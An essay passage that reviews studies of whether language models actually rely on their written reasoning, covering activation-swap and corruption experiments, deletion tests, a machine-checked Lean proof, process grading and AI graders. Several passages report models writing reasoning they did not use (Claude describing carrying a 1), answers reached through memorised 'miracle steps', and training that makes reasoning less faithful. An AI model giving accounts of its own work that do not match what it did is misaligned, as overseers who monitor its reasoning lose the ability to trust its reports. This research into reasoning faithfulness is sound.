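A researcher can leave the text alone and alter how the model represents it, which avoids planting false sentences. The model turns each word into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. Later words draw on the activations of earlier ones. In one example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude internally represented Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step.

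Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied this method to steps that a model had written down. They invented facts about things with meaningless names, so that the model could not answer from memory. Suppose that the prompt contains these facts:

- The blen of Tavo is Miro.
- The sull of Miro is Keda.
- The sull of Pesk is Rund.

The question asks for the sull of the blen of Tavo. The model should write Miro as its first step and Keda as its answer. The researchers run the model on a second version of the prompt, in which the blen of Tavo is Pesk, and record the activations where it writes Pesk. They then return to the first version, replace the activations for Miro with the recorded ones, and let the model continue. If the model uses its written step, it should now answer Rund, the sull of Pesk.

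This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, because an intervention that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce Rund. The real questions needed two to six lookups. In Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's four-billion-parameter model, 76.9% of the swaps produced the predicted answer. Putting the same activations in a random place produced it 11.3% of the time.

The researchers also edited the text of the same steps, making changes like replacing "Miro" with "Pesk", and the model then gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates how much an answer depends on the written steps, by 20 percentage points on the shortest questions.

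Their control experiment makes this doubtful. The names in the prompt are meaningless, so a correct answer has to depend on the relevant fact given there. But when they swapped that fact's activations, only 83% of the swaps produced the predicted answer. If the method misses about one in six cases where the dependence is certain, it cannot show that 88.2% is too high. The swap also leaves the original word in the text and in the model's first few layers, so that word may still affect how the model processes later words. Swapping therefore probably understates dependence, though text editing may overstate it because models are suggestible.

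### Why the two studies disagree about difficulty

Jia and Mu found that written steps mattered more on harder questions, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found no such pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the proportion of steps that the answer depended on stayed between 75% and 79% whether a question needed two lookups or six. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% to 29.7%, which they interpret as the model's written reasoning becoming narration that doesn't affect the answer as the task gets harder.

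The disagreement is partly about what "hard" means. Jia and Mu judged difficulty by how often the model got that type of question wrong. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted lookups, but six easy lookups may not be hard for a capable model.

The studies also measure dependence differently. The corruption experiment generally counted a wrong answer as an error carried through from the reasoning, while the swapping experiment counted only the predicted wrong answer. If an intervention confuses a model and it gives some other wrong answer, it will therefore look dependent on its steps in the first experiment but not in the second. Jia and Mu reduced this problem by keeping only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but they acknowledge that the cause of a wrong answer can be ambiguous.

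Qwen3-1.7B does seem to have lost track of the steps on long questions. Its text-editing score was 9 to 19 points above its swapping score at every length, so the text-editing score must have fallen from at least 77% on the shortest questions to at most 49% on the longest. On long questions, then, the model often failed to follow even a change that was visible in the text. It may have scored low on swapping because it could not carry an altered step through several more lookups, not because it had stopped using what it wrote.

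Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, helps explain the rest. In this experiment, four boxes contain the letters A, B, C and D. The model follows a list of swaps and writes down the contents of all four boxes after each one. Xin replaces one of these lines with a different arrangement. For example, if the boxes should contain B, A, C, D, Xin might write D, A, C, B. If the next instruction is to swap the last two boxes, a model that relies on its text will write D, A, B, C.

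A wrong arrangement of letters is much harder for a model to recover from than a wrong number of apples. The number of apples is in the question, so the model can look it up again and redo one sum. To recover the right arrangement, it would have to redo all the earlier swaps without writing anything. Xin tested whether models could do that by asking for only the final arrangement. With four or more swaps, every model that was competent when it wrote out the steps did no better without them than guessing among the 24 possible arrangements.

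When the models needed their written steps, the more capable ones followed the altered line almost every time. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 16–18% for the smallest models to 97–100% for the largest, which have 14 billion parameters. Some of this rise reflects competence, since a model that can't keep track of the letters can't follow an altered arrangement either. But among the more competent models, the larger ones still followed the altered line more often when Xin counted only problems where they had got the earlier steps right.

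Counting every wrong answer as dependence on the written reasoning can overstate that dependence. After a line of its reasoning was altered, the smallest untuned Qwen3 model followed the change 16% of the time and gave some other wrong answer 77% of the time. Counting both as dependence would have given a rate of 93%.

A question's difficulty matters mainly because it affects whether the model can work out the answer without writing down its reasoning. If it can, a corrupted step does little harm. Otherwise, a capable model will reason from the corrupted step to a wrong answer, while a weak one may go wrong for an unrelated reason.

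### Larger models

Jia and Mu, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, and Xin tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial systems have. Tests on small models can show, for example, that a written step can determine an answer and that a model can reach the right answer in spite of one. Researchers can also use small models to develop methods that need access to the activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders. But the percentages will not carry over to stronger models, because how much a model can do without writing it down changes as models improve. It changed even among the small models Xin tested. Without written steps, the smallest tuned Qwen3 model solved 9% of the problems with two swaps, and the largest solved 58%.

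Xin also cites a 2026 study of 13 models by Ashwath Vaithinathan Aravindan and Mayank Kejriwal, who inserted errors into mathematical reasoning and found that larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones. This fits the same account, since the question usually still contains the information needed to correct the error.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, most of them much larger, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. They also compared the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. This led them to distinguish three kinds of reasoning:

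- In genuine reasoning, writing steps raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and more than 20% of the deletions change the answer.
- In scaffolding, writing steps raises accuracy by as much, but deleting any one of them seldom matters.
- In decorative reasoning, writing steps makes little difference to accuracy, and neither does deleting them.

The idea of scaffolding is useful because a model may need to write something before it can answer correctly, without needing any particular sentence. Researchers have found that some models can solve problems they would otherwise fail if they first produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Apparently the extra text gives them room for more computation. If a chain of thought helps only in this way, a correct answer is not evidence for what its steps assert.

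The sorting of particular models is much less convincing. Basu and Chakraborty's main example of genuine reasoning is OpenAI's o4-mini. When it classified reviews as positive or negative, 88.3% of deletions from its reasoning changed its answer. But when they showed it the review with just one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. A model that guessed would have repeated it about half the time. Perhaps the program that read the replies often failed to find an answer in them. If it counted those replies as changed answers, the 88.3% may be very weak evidence that o4-mini relied on its reasoning.

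Their main example of scaffolding has the same problem. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% on arithmetic problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly. But it scored between 0% and 3% on the reviews when it answered directly. Basu and Chakraborty tried several wordings of the request and concluded that Kimi really cannot answer without reasoning. A model that could not judge reviews would still get about half of them right by guessing, so something else must have gone wrong.

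Their low figures are more believable but easy to explain. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning changed GPT-5.4's verdict on a review only 0.1% of the time. The model still had the review's text, and it hardly needs written reasoning to classify "very, very slow" as a complaint.

### The case against reading the steps as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people should check a model's written reasoning by other means before treating it as an account of how the model reached its answer. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on the assumption that written reasoning is such an account.

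Their main argument is that a model processes information along many paths at once, while a chain of thought describes a single sequence of steps, so the text describes at best some of what produced the answer. They also point to cases in which the text must have left something out. For instance, a model may calculate that the longest side of a triangle is 16, which is wrong, and then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment, so anyone who followed its written steps would get a different answer.

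Editing a model's written reasoning does not fully settle whether its answer depended on that reasoning, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would have written. The model's reaction may then reflect how odd the text is rather than how much the original step mattered. This worry is stronger for edits that confidently assert a wrong answer than for Xin's altered arrangements, which look just like the lines the models normally write.

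Defenders of chains of thought reply that on hard tasks the text is part of the computation, since the model cannot reach the answer without it. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen, and that even incomplete written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model. But they require an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer. None of the experiments above comes close to showing that a chain of thought meets this standard.

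We can say that an answer depended on a written step without a full account of the model's computation, just as we can say that a success depended on Bohr's energy levels without knowing everything he was thinking. A chain of thought is incomplete, so we shouldn't believe that it mentions everything that mattered, but some of what it does mention may still have mattered.

### Steps with a backup

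A correct answer after a corrupted step is harder to interpret than a wrong one. The model may never have used the step, or it may have used the step originally and reached the answer another way once the step was corrupted. Jia and Mu's results fit either possibility, though they describe the written reasoning on easy questions as decorative.

Suppose that a model uses half of its written steps, on easy and hard questions alike. On easy questions, it can recover from the loss of a used step 92% of the time, and on hard questions only 18% of the time. Corrupting a step it does not use never changes the answer. Errors would then carry through at these rates:

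easy questions: 0.5 × (1 − 0.92) = 4%

hard questions: 0.5 × (1 − 0.18) = 41%

These are almost exactly the rates that Jia and Mu found for Gemma on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, although this imaginary model uses its reasoning equally often on both. The rise from 4% to 41% may therefore occur because backups become scarcer as questions get harder, not because the model uses its written reasoning more. On the same assumptions, a correct answer after a corrupted step on an easy question raises the probability that the model had not used the step only from 50% to 0.5/0.96, or 52%.

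Backups occur in practice. Researchers who study the insides of language models often disable a component to see what it does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that later components may adjust to the loss, so that the behaviour partly survives and the researchers underestimate how much the disabled component contributed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports something similar for written steps. In that study, researchers learned little from interfering with one step at a time, and they concluded that the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

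Backup routes to an answer could explain even Basu and Chakraborty's lowest figures, though they argue otherwise. They reason that if a model has k independent routes, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so at most 1/k of deletions should change the answer. Since only 0.1% of deletions changed GPT-5.4's verdicts on reviews, they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But their premise implies at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough. If a deletion breaks one of two routes, the other still leads to the answer, so no single deletion changes it.

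A better way to look for a backup is to remove two things together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this inside models, by removing the main set of components behind a behaviour and seeing which others then become important. The same method could work for written steps. Take a step S and a possible alternative route B:

| What the model did | Remove S | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
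| Used B, with no backup | Same answer | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Used S, with B as a backup | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes |
| Used B, with S as a backup | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes |

Removing S alone gives the same result in every row. Removing both S and B, and removing B alone, can show that the model had a spare route. But no combination of removals separates the last two rows, where the model had the same two routes but used a different one in each. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what the model computes when nobody interferes, as Anthropic did with the addition. Removing steps identifies the ones a model could not replace, which is closer to what Psillos meant by an indispensable posit than to what Lyons meant by a posit that scientists actually used.

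## What a correct AI answer supports among its other claims

A model can use a false step to reach a correct answer, much as Laplace used latent caloric to correct the predicted speed of sound. It can also write a true step that it never used, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. So someone deciding what to believe has to ask whether the written steps are true and whether the model relied on them.

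Suppose that someone drops a stone down a well, hears the splash two seconds later and asks an AI how far down the water is. The AI answers that it is about 20 metres down. A measured rope then shows that it is 18.5 metres down, which is close enough. The AI's reply contained other claims too, and the rope bears on some of them more than others:

| Part of the reply | Example | What the rope supports |
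|---|---|---|
| Checked answer | The water is about 20 metres down | This claim, directly |
| Steps the answer follows from | A stone falls 4.9 × t² metres in t seconds, and this one fell for two seconds | The steps taken together, but only roughly |
| Background claim | Well water from this depth is usually safe to drink | Nothing, unless it shows that the AI is reliable about such things |
| Commentary | The AI allowed for air resistance, which made no difference | Nothing about what the AI did |

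The steps give 4.9 × 2², or 19.6 metres. The formula was already almost beyond doubt, so the rope measurement mainly supports the timing. The sound took about a twentieth of a second to come back up the well, so under the weaker-claim rule the timing step gets credit only for the claim that the stone fell for roughly two seconds.

Measuring the depth with a rope did not test the background claim, which matters most to anyone who is thirsty. It also did not test the commentary, meaning the AI's claims about its own work, because the water would have been 18.5 metres down whether or not the model had considered air resistance.

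Researchers who grade AI answers do not seem to have compared their findings with selective realism. Dividing credit among an answer's claims this way therefore extrapolates from philosophers' arguments about scientific theories, and it has to be judged separately for each kind of answer.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

An answer's dependencies are easiest to trace when the answer is a theorem with a machine-checked proof. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space leaves one line, its axis, where it was. The problem is whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions: whether every bounded linear operator on the space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Matemáticas y sus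 fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Such a proof works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem as an exact formal statement, together with a proof that refers by name to every definition and earlier theorem it uses.
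2. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from what came before.
3. The earlier theorems have stored proofs of their own, so another program can follow the names back until it reaches the axioms, which are the statements that Lean accepts without proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that prints the axioms behind any theorem. Most proofs need at most three standard ones. If the author has left a gap, even in a lemma (a smaller theorem proved along the way), an extra axiom appears in the list. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced Claude's main theorems back through 55,855 definitions, lemmas and other items, and found only the three standard axioms. Three separately written kernels accepted the proof.

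When a derivation is written in Lean, there is no dispute about where it begins and ends or what its author left unsaid. Nobody has such a record of how Kepler derived the sun's rotation.

A machine-checked proof also reverses the usual direction of support. Arago's observation of the bright spot gave people a reason to believe Fresnel's premises. But nobody can observe that an operator has no invariant subspace. Mathematicians believe the theorem because the kernel has checked the steps, so the steps need no support from the theorem.

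Every lemma the kernel has checked is therefore as secure as the final result, even if the final result doesn't use it. A project can produce many checked lemmas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days for the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's theorem. The distinction between working and idle posits still matters for the axioms, because the kernel accepts those without proof.

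### Used lemmas that another proof could avoid

The list of axioms describes one particular proof. One of the three standard axioms is the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection without giving a rule for picking it. When Go Check Yourself set one of the checkers to disallow this axiom, the checker rejected Claude's proof. So this proof uses the axiom, but another proof of the same theorem might not.

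A proof can depend on an axiom by accident. *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026), a note for a course on Lean, gives an example from 2023. An elementary lemma about whole numbers in one of Lean's libraries states that the smaller of x + 1 and y + 1 is one more than the smaller of x and y. The lemma depended on the axiom of choice because an automatic tool for splitting a proof into cases had introduced it. *The Lean Language Reference* shows that a small program for finding the next odd number depends on all three axioms.

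Lean therefore records what a proof used, but not whether another proof could do without it. One alternative proof would show that a lemma was avoidable, but showing that every possible proof needs it is usually much harder. According to the course note, nobody can state the question directly as a proposition about Lean's proofs, because Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical.

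### What the kernel leaves out

The kernel checks a formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement means what the paper says. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine compares the two, and a separate document lists the differences. The paper builds its operator as the limit "in norm" of simpler ones, meaning that the simpler operators eventually come close to it on all vectors of length one at once. In Lean the limit is only "strong", meaning that they eventually come close on each vector, but perhaps much later on some than on others.

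A norm limit is always a strong limit, but the reverse is not true. The formal proof therefore derives the theorem from the weaker claim. A reader who believes the stronger claim has to rely on the paper's written argument, which Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed.

Small differences in wording can matter far more than this. Go Check Yourself removed the word "closed" from the theorem. Without it, the theorem would say that the operator has no invariant subspaces of any kind, which is false. Applying the operator repeatedly to a non-zero vector and taking all finite linear combinations of the results gives an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space. The auditors confirmed that Claude's proof no longer worked for the altered statement and proved that the statement was false.

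The Lean manual recommends treating an unreviewed AI proof as if its author might be trying to mislead. This means writing the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file and having several kernels check the proof against it. These checks cover the theorem but not the prose around it. The paper ends with a note that an internal model found the proof on 14 November, and it acknowledges that Claude had read a related construction by OpenAI on 5 November. Both claims are commentary, and checking them would require Anthropic's records.

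However, a claim that follows from a checked answer deserves as much belief as the answer, whether or not the derivation used it. In 2023 the Swedish mathematician Per Enflo posted a paper arguing that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a non-trivial invariant subspace. Claude's proof does not use the claim that Enflo was mistaken, but the theorem entails it.

### Correct answers with faulty steps

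Most AI answers come without a checked proof, and people often check only the final answer, which is called outcome grading. Process grading also checks the steps. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which is about AI tutors, gives an example of how the two can disagree. Some students work out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front. They get −3, which is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

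Several recent studies have graded AI systems both ways. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used math competition problems, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) also used math problems, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used very hard physics questions.

| Study | Correct answers | Share with faulty steps | What counted as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
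| Guo and colleagues | 117 | 50% | Any step that did not follow from the earlier ones, including a guess |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 | 16% | Any false statement |
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | 996 | 7% | A low score, mostly for leaving out steps of a standard solution |

The definitions probably account for much of the spread. Guo's graders faulted a model for spotting a pattern in a few examples without proving it. On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where the proof is usually the hard part, the models got 13 answers right but gave sound reasoning for none of them. Yeadon's graders counted a missing proof as an error only if it led to a false statement. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives an AI grader instructions closer to Guo's, which treat a skipped step as a flaw. Guo's team also tested older models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, while Yeadon's tested GPT-5.5, Claude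 Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table therefore can't show whether models' reasoning has improved.

Yeadon's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a correct answer supports the steps behind it. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had no errors, so a randomly chosen solution had a 55% chance of being error-free. All 130 were among the 154 solutions with correct answers, so knowing that the answer was correct raises that chance to 84%. This is substantial support for the steps as a whole, but it leaves about one chance in six that they contain an error.

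It matters where the false statements are. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 correct solutions that contained errors by what the error did:

- in eight, the model made the error while exploring an approach, or corrected it before reaching the answer;
- in seven, the error was in a supplementary claim;
- in seven, it was a slip in a calculation that did not affect the answer;
- in two, the argument for the answer failed.

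A selective realist would expect this pattern. Fifteen of the errors were in claims the answer did not depend on, and in seven more the answer depended on only part of the claim. Just over 1% of the correct answers had no valid argument behind them. But these numbers are small and rely on judgement. Physicists and AI graders working separately agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24.

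In one of the two failures, the question asked which properties of a violin change when a player puts a mute on its bridge, and whether the last of them goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the strength of a vibration decreases, but the question was about the vibration's frequency, which also goes down because the mute adds mass. A guess between two answers has an even chance of being right, so the correct answer hardly supported the model's argument.

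### Why a faulty argument can end well

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the faults behind a small model's correct answers into six types. Sometimes an invalid method happens to give the right result, as when someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4. In other cases, a model assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, and it turns out to be. The type they found most troubling was the miracle step, where the correct answer suddenly appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

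To find out where miracle steps come from, they made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model's reasoning had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where it had other faults. They suspect the model had often memorised the answer. If so, the correct answer is no evidence for the reasoning around it.

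Larger models had the same weakness. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning. On these, GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These problems invite such mistakes, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

Changing the question is a good way to test suspect reasoning, just as a novel prediction is a good way to test a theory. A pupil who understands subtraction will also get (−5) − (−8) right, but a model that has memorised an answer will probably fail when the numbers change.

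Checking that an answer follows from the steps is a poor substitute for checking the steps themselves. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam and asked only for answers, but the models explained themselves anyway in 58% of the responses that could be graded. An AI judge found that the answer followed from the explanation in 93% of these cases, but that the reasoning was correct in only 56%. So in at least 37% of them, the answer followed from faulty reasoning.

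### Grading the outcome or the process

The choice between outcome and process grading also affects how models learn. Companies often train models by rewarding correct final answers, because a program can check these easily. Such training rewards a lucky guess or a memorised answer as much as a sound argument. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which this kind of training made models' written reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing their accuracy.

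Mang and colleagues instead rewarded a small model according to a list of requirements for each problem's solution. Miracle steps fell by 71%. On a set of competition problems, the share that the model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 27% to 63%. So process grading can work, but it needs a grader who can recognise a bad step. For most AI-generated text, the only affordable grader is another AI.

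AI graders tend to infer sound steps from a correct answer, which selective realists warn against. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without being shown the correct answer. When shown the answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. But they flagged about 8 points fewer of the solutions that had a faulty step and a correct answer, a drop that could be due to chance.

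The researchers then told seven of the graders that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The graders' rate of flagging these faulty solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Even when a grader had earlier identified the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution 55% of the time. This could easily happen outside an experiment, because answer keys contain mistakes. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

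A correct answer makes sound steps more likely, so the graders had some reason to trust the answer key. They were wrong to let it outweigh an error they had already found.

### When a good record supports unchecked claims

None of this helps the person at the well decide whether to drink the water. The best reason to believe the AI about the water is its record. If it has been right whenever anyone checked, perhaps it is right here too. This source-level credit can extend to claims that had no part in any checked answer.

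David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that we don't need to check first, since people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another. Reid's view is hard to extend to a language model because it appeals to human nature. Hume's view applies more easily, but whether we should believe a model's answer then depends on which experience is relevant.

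A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to be a good source, which is right 95% of the time, or a mediocre one, which is right 60% of the time. Before any checks, the probability that a given claim is true is halfway between these, or 0.775. Then someone checks ten answers, and all are correct. A good source would manage this about 60% of the time and a mediocre one only 0.6% of the time, so the probability that the source is good rises to

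0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.60¹⁰) ≈ 0.99

If the same reliability governs an unchecked claim, the probability of that claim is now

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.60 ≈ 0.95

But an AI could be good at calculating depths and mediocre on drinking water. If a separate reliability governs the unchecked claim, the ten correct answers have no bearing on it, and its probability stays at 0.775. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the reliability is shared should give the claim a probability of

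0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.775 ≈ 0.83

Even a thousand more correct answers of the same kind would leave this figure at about 0.83, because they would be just as likely whether or not the reliability was shared. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI's background claims would learn much more by checking a few of those claims, even if the answers are easier to check. If one turns out to be true, the probability that the next is true rises to about 0.86, and after three true claims it is about 0.91.

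The calculation also assumes that the ten correct answers were the only ones anybody checked. A mediocre source gets about ten answers right out of every seventeen, and an admirer could publish just those ten. This is a reason not to infer too much from famous successes such as Claude's proof, because companies have much more reason to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they fail on.

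### How far reliability carries over

The 30% figure was invented, and nobody has a general way to estimate the real one. A person's record can be a poor guide even within one subject. Newton was right about much of optics, but he wrongly thought that the coloured fringes in lens telescopes could not be removed. An AI's record can also mislead because training often rewards the kinds of answer that a program can check, so the AI may be most reliable where people can test it.

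Some evidence suggests that accuracy varies a lot between tasks. Basu and Chakraborty report that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92% of arithmetic problems correctly, but only 42% of medical questions, and sorted only 36% of news stories into the right one of four topics. The last figure is suspiciously low for such an easy task. They attribute it to real mistakes, but their other results give reason to suspect that their program misread some replies. In the same study, Claude Opus scored between 86% and 96% on all six kinds of task, so reliability seems to carry over from one task to another much better in some models than in others.

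A model that is good at one skill can still be poor at a closely related one. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct mathematical solutions, replaced one step in each with a plausible step that did not follow, and tested three models as graders.

| Grader | Bad steps flagged | Good steps wrongly flagged | Bad step located in the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% |
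| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% |

Of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged the most bad steps when it was shown only the step and what came before it, partly because it flagged so many steps, including good ones. It did worst when it had to find the bad step in a whole solution. All three models were also poor at detecting missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of a solution, the models still rated its completeness at around 3 out of 4. Someone who had checked only how often DeepSeek caught bad steps would have trusted it too much on the other two tasks.

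Yeadon's physics solutions give more reason to trust side remarks on the same subject as the answer. Only seven of the 154 correct solutions had their first error in a supplementary claim. Nobody counted the supplementary claims or looked for errors after the first, so these figures don't give an error rate for such claims. But they suggest that a model that gets a hard physics question right is usually right about the physics it mentions in passing. They are much weaker evidence about the model's claims on other subjects, such as whether the water in a well is safe to drink.
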